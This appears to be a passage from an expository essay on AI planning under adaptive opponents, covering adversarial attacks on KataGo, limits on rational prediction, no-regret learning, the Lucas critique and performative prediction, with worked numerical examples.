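| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

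All four adversaries still used rings, but varied the rings' shapes or the stones inside them. A person who understands the trick can defend against every variant, and Tseng and colleagues say even novices can learn how. The programs seem to have learned specific examples without learning what they have in common. A new trick also got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason.

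The defences had some effect. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 version lost only 27 percent of games when it examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary, trained separately against the nine-round defender, won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that mixes transformer layers with the usual kind. This network greatly reduces the success of the original attack, though according to Tseng and colleagues, similar work left some of the weakness in place.

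In the nine-round experiment, training attackers to find weaknesses took 18 times as much computing as training defenders to repair them. Faster ways of finding attacks might therefore help defenders a great deal. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which a program plays badly, without training an attacker.

This problem also occurs outside Go. In a card game studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents that were closely matched against one another were 28 points apart against a program that learned to exploit them, although each defence had only one such test. Someone choosing between two AI strategists by having them play each other could easily pick the more exploitable one.

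KataGo had the exact rules of Go, so its failures did not come from poor specification. They came from its learned evaluation of positions, which unlimited search would have corrected. More can therefore go wrong after someone has described a problem perfectly than the bottleneck thesis implies. But the failures weaken the transfer argument more, because T2 and T3 rest on the assumption that a planner who is better on average stays ahead once its opponents respond.

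The attackers had two advantages that a rival state might lack. They could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, and KataGo did not learn from its defeats. A state cannot practise against a copy of its enemy's staff, but if the enemy relies on a commercial AI adviser, the state might buy the same adviser and practise against that.

Ordinary play is still a poor way to beat KataGo. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, studied it for months and then beat it two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Before the match, many experts would have counted a single win as a success. In International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin says nobody can currently beat AI in an even game, but this is true only of people who play normal Go.

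Shin also remarked that KataGo avoids desperate risks even when it is behind. This is expected of a program that chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, since such an opponent would see through any trap. A few traps might still have been worth setting against a human, who could miss the best reply.

### Can rational players predict each other?

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved that in some games perfectly rational players cannot all learn to predict each other's behavior. A planner may therefore be unable to keep ahead of an adapting opponent by predicting each change.

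Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies every day for snacks instead of money, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each snack. If Alice predicts that Bob will show tails, she will show tails to match him. But if Bob also predicts well, he expects her tails and shows heads to avoid a match, so her prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other knows the probabilities.

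A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same. Suppose Bob values a win with heads at 1.03, a win with tails at 1 and any loss at −1. He is indifferent only if he thinks Alice will show heads with a probability of exactly 203/403, or about 50.4 percent. His forecast depends on his initial beliefs and the record of past play. On any given day there are only finitely many possible records, so he has finitely many possible forecasts. His tastes could take any value in a continuous range, so the probability that they make him indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero. Bob therefore never chooses at random, and neither does Alice, for the same reason.

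This version of the argument applies to players who ignore the future, and the economist James Jordan had published one like it in 1993. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The underlying game is a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action some chance.
- Small random differences in the players' tastes, fixed before play begins, change the payoffs slightly, and each player knows only their own.
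- The players learn about each other only from the actions they observe.
- They always do exactly what is best according to their forecasts.

Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero. Play also fails to settle near an equilibrium. The result holds for every method of learning, so a more intelligent player could not avoid it.

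Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that rational players do learn to predict each other if each begins by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose Alice believes that Bob makes his choice each day by tossing a biased coin, and she tries to work out the bias. If Bob in fact reasons his way to a definite choice, the possibilities she is considering do not include what he is really doing, and more data will not change that.

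The theorem covers less than its title suggests. The bakery and the roaster both gain from being predictable, so nothing stops them from learning each other's habits. The theorem also depends heavily on exact rationality, since a player who didn't mind losing a tiny fraction of a penny could toss a coin. Alice may also lose very little by failing to predict Bob, because she can come close to breaking even by tossing a fair coin every day.

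### Good results without prediction

No-regret learning algorithms improve on the fair coin. One of them is Hedge, and Diplodocus used a variant of it for planning. After every round, Hedge computes the total each action would have earned so far against the opponent's actual choices. It then picks its next action at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\eta G(a)}$, where $G(a)$ is the total for action $a$ and $\eta$ controls how strongly Hedge favors actions with higher totals.

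Regret here compares the player's earnings with those of the best single action over all the rounds. With $n$ actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a suitable $\eta$, Hedge's expected regret per round after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}},$$

whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies for £1, that is about 1.2p a round after 10,000 rounds. If Bob shows heads 70 percent of the time, always showing heads would earn Alice 40p a round, so Hedge earns her nearly 39p. If Bob is as cunning as possible, she still loses no more than 1.2p a round, because always showing heads or always showing tails would at least have broken even. She gets most of the profit from Bob's crudest habit and almost all the safety of the fair coin, without forecasting anything.

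However, low regret is a modest standard. If Bob strictly alternated between heads and tails, playing the same action every round would do no better than break even. Hedge could therefore earn nothing and still have no regret, even though a player who spotted the pattern would win £1 every round.

Low regret can also be misleading when the opponent responds to the player. Suppose two bakeries set a high or a low price for the same loaf each week. They earn £50 each if both prices are high and £20 each if both are low. If only one bakery sets a low price, it earns £60 and the other earns £10. The first bakery uses Hedge to set its price, and the rival copies the price that the first bakery charged the week before. Hedge compares what each price would have earned against the rival's past prices. The low price would have earned £10 more than the high price every week, so Hedge settles on it.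 The rival follows, and both earn £20 a week.

Hedge has almost no regret now, although a steady high price would have earned the bakery £50 a week. Hedge calculates regret as if the rival's past prices were fixed, but the rival set them in response to the bakery's prices. To see what it is missing, the bakery needs a model of how the rival would have reacted to prices the bakery did not charge.

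## The Lucas critique

The bakery's pricing program treated its rival's past prices as fixed, although they depended on the bakery's own. A government can make the same mistake about millions of households and firms, even though they aren't trying to defeat it. They decide how much to save, hire and charge partly by what they expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy, they change their behavior, and a model fitted to their old behavior no longer predicts what they do. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

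### Why a good forecasting model can mislead a planner

The models that Lucas criticized had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ lists what the government controls, such as tax rates, and $\varepsilon_t$ stands for random shocks. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of each extra pound of income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist would put two different series of future tax rates into the equation and leave $\theta$ alone. Lucas argued that $\theta$ would change too:

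- The parameters describe the decision rules of households and firms.
- Households and firms choose those rules to suit the prices, incomes and taxes they expect.
- A new policy, once people know about it, changes what they have reason to expect.
- Conclusion: a new policy changes the parameters, so a model estimated under the old policy gives wrong answers about the new one.

Suppose households spend according to the long-run income they expect, which they estimate from their recent earnings. An economist who studies them will find that spending follows an average of recent incomes. If the government then announces a permanent extra £100 a month, households that believe it will raise their spending at once. The economist's equation predicts a slow rise, because the extra money raises the average only gradually.

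Lucas accepted that the big economic models of his day forecast the next few quarters well. But forecasters got those results by constantly adjusting the models. If an equation had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant by the average error. He thought the parameters kept drifting partly because people were changing their decision rules. A model that needs this kind of adjustment can be accurate about the next quarter and still be useless for predicting the long-run effects of a new policy. The neural network that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity had a similar weakness, though planets, unlike people, don't change their behaviour in response to interventions.

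### Buying jobs with inflation

Lucas's main target was the belief that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) traces the critique to an earlier argument by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, which a small example can show. Suppose that unemployment $U$, in percent, depends on how far inflation $\pi$ exceeds the inflation $\pi^e$ that people expect:

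$$U = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e).$$

Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products, and hire. For many years inflation has varied around 2 percent and everybody has expected 2 percent. Putting $\pi^e = 2$ into the equation gives

$$U = 6 - 0.5\,\pi.$$

A planner with records of inflation and unemployment will find this second equation, which fits every year perfectly. It implies that 6 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 percent. The government then sets inflation at 6 percent, and each year people move the inflation rate they expect halfway towards the actual rate.

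| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Planner's forecast of unemployment | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Second year | 6% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Third year | 6% | 5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Eventually | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| First year back at 2% inflation | 2% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

The government ends up with the old unemployment rate and three times the inflation. Bringing inflation back down is painful unless people believe in advance that it will fall. If they do, expected inflation drops to 2 percent immediately and unemployment stays at 5 percent.

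More records from the old days would not have saved the planner. As long as people always expected 2 percent, the two equations gave the same answer every year, and a thousand years of data could not have told them apart. Friedman and Phelps reached the right one by thinking about what people want. Workers and firms care about what their money will buy, so inflation that everybody has allowed for should make no difference to hiring. This counts somewhat against premise B3 of the bottleneck argument, that reasoning cannot supply missing facts. Lucas noted that the fitted equations had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the worsening of the trade-off that followed. (Keynesian economists looked for other causes of that worsening, so it was not a clean test.)

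A government that relies on surprises also makes them less effective. In Lucas's own version of the model, a seller sees the price of its product rise and cannot tell whether all prices are rising or only this one. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general level around what people expected, the seller treats a fraction

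$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

of any surprise as a real improvement. When the two variances are equal, that fraction is one half. If the government makes inflation so erratic that $\sigma^2$ triples, the fraction falls to a quarter, and the 0.5 in the example becomes 0.25.

### An underestimated tax credit

The old model can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much a tax credit for buying equipment would raise investment, assuming that firms would regard the credit as permanent. But governments often offer such credits temporarily during a slump, so that firms will invest before the credit ends.

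If a machine costs £100 and loses 15 percent of its value each year, and a firm's capital costs 14 percent a year, owning the machine for a year costs the firm £29. A permanent 10 percent credit lowers the price of new machines to £90 and the value of used ones in proportion, so owning the machine for a year costs £26.10, a saving of £2.90. If the credit lasts only one year, the firm pays £90 now and has a machine worth £85 when the credit ends, so owning it for that year costs £17.60, a saving of £11.40.

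Firms also invest slightly less in years without a credit, because a new credit would lower the value of the machines they already own. A one in five chance of a credit next year adds £1.70 to the cost of owning a machine. Introducing the credit therefore changes that cost by £13.10, about 4.5 times the £2.90 change in the permanent case. Lucas reached the same ratio with these rates, though he expected it to be somewhat smaller if firms took time to adjust.

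### Modelling what people want

The remedy is to write the parameters as a function $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the government's rule for setting taxes or interest rates. To find this function, an economist models people's preferences, production technology and the way people form expectations, then works out their best decision rules under each policy. Such a model is called structural. The usual kind in macroeconomics is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, in which households and firms plan ahead under uncertainty and prices adjust to make their plans compatible.

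The same remedy works for the bakery's new timetable, which brings the van to café A at 7:42 instead of 7:10. Suppose the café has been ordering 30 loaves a day, and its till records show that it sells 12 of them before 7:42. If early customers won't wait, the café will order 18 under the new timetable. All the data for this prediction come from the old timetable, but the prediction also depends on an assumption about what the customers want.

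A full structural model takes a lot of work to build. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an easier method, which keeps an existing model and replaces only the part that describes expectations. The method assumes that people forecast as well as they could according to economic theory. The paper applies it to two established models of the American economy to simulate different rates of steady money growth.

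Structural models also need more search than the models they replaced, because the planner has to solve the planning problems of everyone affected for each policy it considers. If people differ in wealth and all face the same unpredictable shocks, each person's best plan depends on how wealth is distributed across the whole population. The equation for this case is so complex that it has been nicknamed the "Monster equation" (Moll and Ryzhik, 2025, *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*). As in robust optimization, allowing for an unreliable model therefore makes a good solver more useful.

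### Are the deep parameters deep?

Economists call preferences and technology "deep" parameters because they hope that policy changes don't affect them. Lucas granted that technology drifts. Tastes can also change. If café A has no bread for early commuters all winter, some of them will get used to another café and won't come back when the old timetable resumes.

Economists may also describe people wrongly from the start. Most structural models assume rational expectations, meaning that people forecast with the correct probabilities. Moll and Ryzhik call this unrealistic in many applications, since households do not predict prices by tracking everyone else's wealth. They propose models in which people learn from experience instead.

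In the inflation example, the result depends on this choice. If the government announces its plan and people have rational expectations, unemployment never falls below 5 percent. If people instead move their expectations halfway towards the actual rate each year, unemployment stays below 5 percent for several years. But the halfway rule is only a habit, and people might pay closer attention once inflation started to cost them money, so a model that treats their speed of learning as fixed is again open to the Lucas critique.

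Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether structural models hold up better when monetary policy changes. They found evidence that some recent structural models may be less stable than simpler, better-fitting models with no forward-looking behaviour, so including preferences in a model's equations is not enough to make it reliable under new policies.

### Evidence from past changes of policy

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper from two decades earlier. They found "virtually no evidence" confirming the critique. They also tested whether a relation describing how much money people in Britain choose to hold changed when the forces driving it began to behave differently. It did not, and they report that many other studies had similar results.

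Several studies had found that the US Federal Reserve had changed how it responded to inflation and output, yet simple equations that predict the economy from its own recent past often appeared stable throughout. To explain this, Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, built models in which the critique holds by construction and calculated how much it should matter.

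One of the quantities he examined is the share of an output gap that carries over to the next period. (The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it can sustain.) Suppose the central bank more than doubles its response to inflation, from 1.1 to 2.5 points of interest per point of inflation, and doubles its response to the output gap. These changes are about as large as the historical ones. His formula gives the following shares:

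| How much people look ahead | Share carried over, old policy | Share carried over, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A little | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| A moderate amount | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| To an extreme degree | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Rudebusch considered the two middle rows consistent with the empirical estimates. He then generated artificial data from a more realistic model that included the historical policy changes, and found that the simple equations still looked remarkably stable. An earlier study by John Taylor, which compared fixed and floating exchange rates, reached a similar conclusion. In 2001, Jesper Lindé found large shifts, but Rudebusch objected that the model behind them describes the economy poorly.

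This result also weakens Ericsson and Irons's evidence. If statistical tests show little sign of the critique in artificial data where it is true, they could easily miss it in real data. A change that a test can't detect can still matter. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, use a model in which a weak response to inflation leaves the economy with more than one possible equilibrium. In that model, a policy change as large as the Federal Reserve's can account for the fall in the volatility of American inflation and output.

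All of this evidence comes from central banks and governments that adjusted familiar instruments within a working economy. It suggests that old data are often still a fair guide to changes of that size, but it provides very little information about larger ones.

### When past data are enough

A policymaker can sometimes use old data safely by keeping a change small and short. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha helped develop this approach in 2003. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) describes a version in which the central bank departs from its usual rule while the public still expects it to follow that rule, so the relations in the old data still hold. If the departures are large or prolonged, people realize that something has changed.

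Suppose interest rates normally depart from the usual rule by random amounts with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. One departure of a quarter point looks like noise. After eight such departures in a row in the same direction, the average is 2.8 standard errors from zero, and an attentive investor will conclude that the rule has changed.

A planner looking for the best policy can easily exceed this limit. Kitagawa and Martinalli calculated how the Federal Reserve should have set interest rates for eight quarters from the beginning of 2006. The best path was much tighter than the real one and required large surprises for several quarters in a row. They concede that this makes it less credible that the public would have been surprised each time, as the forecast for that path assumes.

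Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed in 2023 that past data can sometimes be enough to predict the effects of a policy, even one that everyone knows about. Their method, which Kitagawa and Martinalli build on, combines the effects of past announcements. Suppose one announcement led people to expect interest rates 1 point higher this year and half a point higher next year, and unemployment rose by 0.2 points. Another left expectations for this year unchanged but raised them by 1 point for next year, and unemployment rose by 0.3 points. A new policy of rates 1 point higher in both years changes expectations as much as the first announcement plus half of the second, so it should raise unemployment by 0.35 points.

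The calculation doesn't require a structural model, but its conditions are demanding. Effects must be proportional and additive, and people must believe the announcement and respond only to the interest rates they expect, not to the rule that produces them. The past must also contain enough different kinds of announcement to build the new policy from. Kitagawa and Martinalli could identify three kinds for their eight-quarter plan.

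The estimated effects are uncertain too. In their simulations, the typical expected loss relative to the best possible decision was about three times as large for a planner who treated the estimates as exact as for one who allowed for the uncertainty, and almost eight times as large with surprise policies.

### Learned models under a new policy

Like the old economic models, programs that learn a model from experience are open to the critique because they fit relations that held while the data was being collected. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measured the problem with DSGE-Gym, a benchmark of eight simulated economies, each run by a structural model. The smallest have 11 variables, and the largest, a model from the European Central Bank, has 230.

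Xu trained several kinds of neural network and a simple linear model to predict each economy one period ahead, using data generated under its normal policy and ordinary shocks. In the simplest economy, their errors on new data of the same kind were between 0.004 and 0.08, where 1 is roughly the size of a normal fluctuation. With shocks five times the normal size, the errors of the more flexible networks rose above 3. Xu summarizes the increase as up to about 40 times.

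Xu also changed the policy, then repeated the test with networks trained on more varied data. The structural model had generated this data under rare shocks and a variety of policies, with no more examples than in the original set. The table gives the errors of the transformer networks after each change of policy.

| Change of policy | Trained on ordinary data | Trained on wider data |
|---|---|---|
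| Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower costs for starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank responds more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Taxes and spending respond more strongly to debt | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Central banks in two countries respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
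| Stronger response to inflation, European Central Bank model | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In the first four rows, the new policy moved the economy to levels of unemployment, carbon or business activity that the networks had never seen. According to Xu's summary, the wider data cut these errors by a factor of 10 to 280 across all the predictors. The reduction reached a factor of about 670 for the linear predictor in the economy with cheaper new firms. In the last four rows, the new policy mostly made fluctuations smaller, so the economy stayed within conditions the networks had seen and there was little error to remove. This agrees with Rudebusch's finding that ordinary changes in interest-rate policy do little damage to simple models.

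The benchmark gives structural models a great advantage because a structural model generates both the training data and the correct answers, so the extra data cannot be wrong. In practice, economists don't know the true model. If the planner in the inflation example had believed that $U = 6 - 0.5\pi$ was structural, it could have generated a million examples at 6 percent inflation, and a network trained on them would have confidently predicted 3 percent unemployment. Xu acknowledges this danger.

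The wider data also covered the kinds of policy Xu later tested, so the networks did not have to extrapolate to them. Xu has not compared the structural model with a cruder way of generating varied data, which might have worked as well. Predicting a single period is also much easier than simulating the years a policy takes to work.

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with economic theory. It trains a program to imitate the saving and working habits of real households, and uses theory for the rest of the model because learning how a whole economy develops from data alone remains difficult. The model's forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8 percent of actual output and consumption, but sudden turning points such as the 2020 pandemic were harder to predict. In a simulated epidemic, a language model that tried out tax policies in the simulation achieved about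 10 percent higher output than one that chose policies directly. However, the simulated households copy past behaviour and may not respond to a new tax as real ones would.

*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) addresses that weakness by letting simulated households learn decision rules that take the tax rates as an input. When the simulated government changes taxes, the households adjust how much they work and save without retraining. The taxes the program found raised the households' welfare well above its level without taxes. But Evans and colleagues had to choose the households' preferences, in this case a particular balance between consumption and leisure. The program can compute how people with those preferences would respond to any tax, but it can't be used to check whether real people share them.

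### Large, visible and lasting changes

Outside economics, too, the critique matters most when a change of conduct is large and other people can see it and expect it to last. Suppose 5,000 lorries cross a border each day, and customs officers search 100 of them at random and find contraband in two. A planner using these records would expect a search of every lorry to find contraband in 100. That forecast should be about right on the first day if nobody has warned the drivers. If the searches become permanent, smugglers will find another route, and officers may soon find almost nothing. The new policy might still succeed, but the planner could not predict from the records where the smugglers would go.

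Strategists often want to change what other people expect, and old records are least reliable for predicting the effects of such changes. A threat deters only people who know about it, and an alliance is worth little if nobody expects it to last. A ministry that has answered every border incident with a letter of protest will have excellent data on how its neighbour responds to letters. But if it publicly adopts a policy of answering with force, predicting the neighbour's response will require a theory of what the neighbour wants.

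Keeping a policy secret helps only for a while. Lucas concluded that governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". If a policy follows no announced pattern, people learn about it slowly and unpredictably, so even a structural model is of little use. A general who expects to win within a week can keep his plan secret and rely on the enemy's old habits, but a government managing a rivalry over decades can't, because its rival will eventually notice what it is doing.

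A machine could compute people's best responses to far more policies than a ministry's staff could. That gives it an advantage only if its assumptions about what those people want and how they form expectations are at least roughly right.

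## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A central bank could push inflation up without changing its policy by publishing a forecast of 6 percent inflation, because firms that believed the forecast would raise their prices in advance. This is an example of reflexivity, in which a forecast, or acting on it, affects the outcome being forecast. The Lucas critique concerns new policies that change people's decision rules, whereas reflexivity can occur even when the policy and the rules stay the same.

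### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. One Wednesday its president notices workers from two factories queuing at the counters, days before payday. They have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. A bank lends out much of the money it holds and can't repay everybody at once, so other depositors who see the queue have good reason to join it. By the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. By contrast, astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet don't change its orbit.

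People who spread such a rumour can later cite the outcome as proof that they were right, and a program that learns from records can make the same mistake. Merton's main example is the American trade unions that excluded Black workers on the grounds that they broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, took work from employers facing strikes. A program trained on those records would have predicted strikebreaking quite accurately, and its predictions would have seemed to justify the exclusion that caused the strikebreaking. In industries where unions began admitting Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared, which was evidence against the unions' belief.

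A forecast can also make itself wrong. If a radio station warns of a long jam on the coast road, enough drivers may stay away to leave the road almost empty, so the warning is useful even though the jam never happens. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of research on such feedback, gives the example of American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. Every pupil who graduates because of that help makes the predictions look less accurate, so judging them by accuracy would penalize the most useful ones.

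### A public forecast that comes true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that feedback of this kind made economic forecasting impossible. He thought that any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that invalidated it, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a paper on election forecasts by Herbert Simon from the same year showed that his conclusion does not follow.

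Suppose 900 drivers would take the coast road if nobody forecast the traffic, and one driver stays away for every two cars the station forecasts. If the station forecasts $F$ cars, then $900 - F/2$ turn up. If it forecasts 900, only 450 turn up, and if it forecasts 450, 675 turn up, so both forecasts are wrong. But if it forecasts 600, exactly 600 turn up, and the forecast is correct.

The general result requires only that the outcome stay within the range of possible forecasts, say from 0 to 1, and vary continuously with the forecast. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the curve starts on or above the diagonal where the two are equal and ends on or below it. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

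The proof doesn't identify which forecast the station should publish. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how much people believe the forecast. If only half of the drivers listen to the radio, so that every four cars in the forecast keep one driver away, the right forecast is 720 instead of 600. Such facts are hard to establish in Simon's own subject, election forecasts. A published lead may attract voters to the leading party or win sympathy for the one that is behind, and Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that researchers still disagree about how strong both effects are.

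*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### The contrarian

The 1954 result requires people's reactions to a forecast to be continuous. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think they so rarely are that the result hardly ever applies. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which it fails completely.

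Suppose a contrarian hears a forecast of how likely she is to come to a party. She stays at home if the forecast is 50 percent or more and comes if it is lower. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, because the real probability is 0 percent after a high forecast and 100 percent after a low one. On the graph, the outcome jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

A crowd of contrarians is easier to predict than a single contrarian. Suppose each of 900 people stays at home if the forecast attendance is above their personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A forecast of 30 percent brings about 70 percent of them, but a forecast of 50 percent brings about half, so it is roughly correct. Such a forecast exists because total attendance falls gradually as the forecast rises, even though each person's decision changes abruptly. The critics'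 objection therefore matters less for traffic and inflation than for a decision by a single foreign leader, which is often what a strategist most wants to predict.

The forecaster can also choose at random. If it tells the single contrarian 49 percent half the time and 50 percent otherwise, she comes to half of the parties, and the forecasts average 49.5 percent. They pass any test that treats 49 and 50 percent as practically the same, even though she always comes after hearing 49 and never after hearing 50. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a randomizing forecaster can efficiently learn to pass a wide range of tests, however abruptly people react. But these forecasts may be of little use. A host who hears "about 50 percent" before every party can't tell which ones the contrarian will attend.

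### Soros's stronger claim

The investor George Soros argues in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2014) that economists who look for universal laws like Newton's have "set themselves an impossible task", because reflexivity and human error make uncertainty a permanent part of life. According to *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World* (2013), he describes two feedback loops, one from people's understanding of the world to their attempts to change it, and one from those attempts back to their understanding. In a passage quoted by Athenarium, he says that financial markets move away from equilibrium as easily as towards it.

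The 1954 result shows that feedback alone can't support the first claim. The drivers on the coast road react to the forecast, but their behaviour still follows a law, $900 - F/2$. Soros also needs human error. Perhaps nobody can learn the formula, or perhaps drivers who heard about it would start to behave differently. He does rely on error, so the theorem doesn't refute him, but his argument then depends on how well people can learn reactions and how long those reactions last.

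Soros's claim about markets can be true even when a correct forecast exists. Suppose 1,320 drivers would use a second road, but every five cars in the forecast keep six of them away, so that $1{,}320 - 1.2F$ turn up. The correct forecast is again 600. But if the station first forecasts 700 and then each week announces the previous week's count, its forecasts run 700, 480, 744, 427 and so on, moving further from 600 each time. On the first road, the same method brings the forecasts steadily closer to 600. Whether a market settles down therefore depends on how strongly people react, which Soros can't derive from reflexivity in general.

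### Forecasting a coin that listens

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their first example is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes those borrowers more likely to default. Companies usually retrain their models on new data to deal with such shifts, as the radio station did when it announced last week's count. Perdomo and colleagues worked out what happens when this retraining is repeated.

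Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of a model, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that the world produces once somebody puts the model to use. $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ is the model's average error on data $\mathcal{D}$. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})).$$

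It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model faces the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. Half are red and half are blue, and the forecaster sees the colour before each toss. Without feedback, red coins land heads 70 percent of the time and blue coins 30 percent, a base effect of 0.2 either side of one half. The forecaster announces a chance of heads of $0.5 + \theta$ for red coins and $0.5 - \theta$ for blue ones. With feedback of 0.25, the announcement changes the real chance to $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.25\,\theta$ for red coins and $0.5 - 0.2 - 0.25\,\theta$ for blue ones.

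A forecaster who ignores the feedback sets $\theta$ at 0.2 and announces a 70 percent chance of heads for red coins, but 75 percent of them then land heads. Repeated retraining raises $\theta$ to 0.25, then to 0.2625, and eventually to about 0.267, where the forecast matches the outcome. But the average squared error, $0.25 - 0.4\,\theta + 0.5\,\theta^2$, is lowest when $\theta$ is 0.4.

| Forecaster | $\theta$ | Forecast for red coins | Red coins that land heads | Average squared error |
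|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Retrains until nothing changes (stable) | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Allows for its own influence (optimal) | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal forecaster exaggerates by ten percentage points and still has the lowest error, because exaggerating makes the coins more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between predicting well by learning how the world is and predicting well by steering it towards something easier to predict. On the stable forecaster's coins, a $\theta$ of 0.4 would have an error of 0.197, worse than the stable forecaster's own, so it does better only because announcing it changes the coins. Rewarding forecasters for accuracy may therefore encourage them to exaggerate.

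The stable forecaster cannot discover this from its records, because its forecasts match the results exactly and every alternative looks worse on the data it has. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber.

### When retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

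Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and $\beta$ limits how strongly the slope of that curve responds to a change in the data. When the forecast is a single number judged by squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition holds if a one-unit change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one unit. The first road has a reaction of 0.5 and meets this condition, while the second has a reaction of 1.2 and does not.

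If the condition fails, retraining may make the predictions swing ever more widely or alternate forever. With the contrarian, the model predicts that she will certainly come, then that she certainly won't, and so on. All-or-nothing decisions can cause the same problem even when feedback is weak. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation service might send everyone leaving a concert down a country road because it looks faster, and so jam it. If the service learned from this and sent everyone along the main road after the next concert, it would be wrong again. Dividing the drivers between the two routes could make both equally fast, but the service would never find that solution by always choosing the route that was faster last time.

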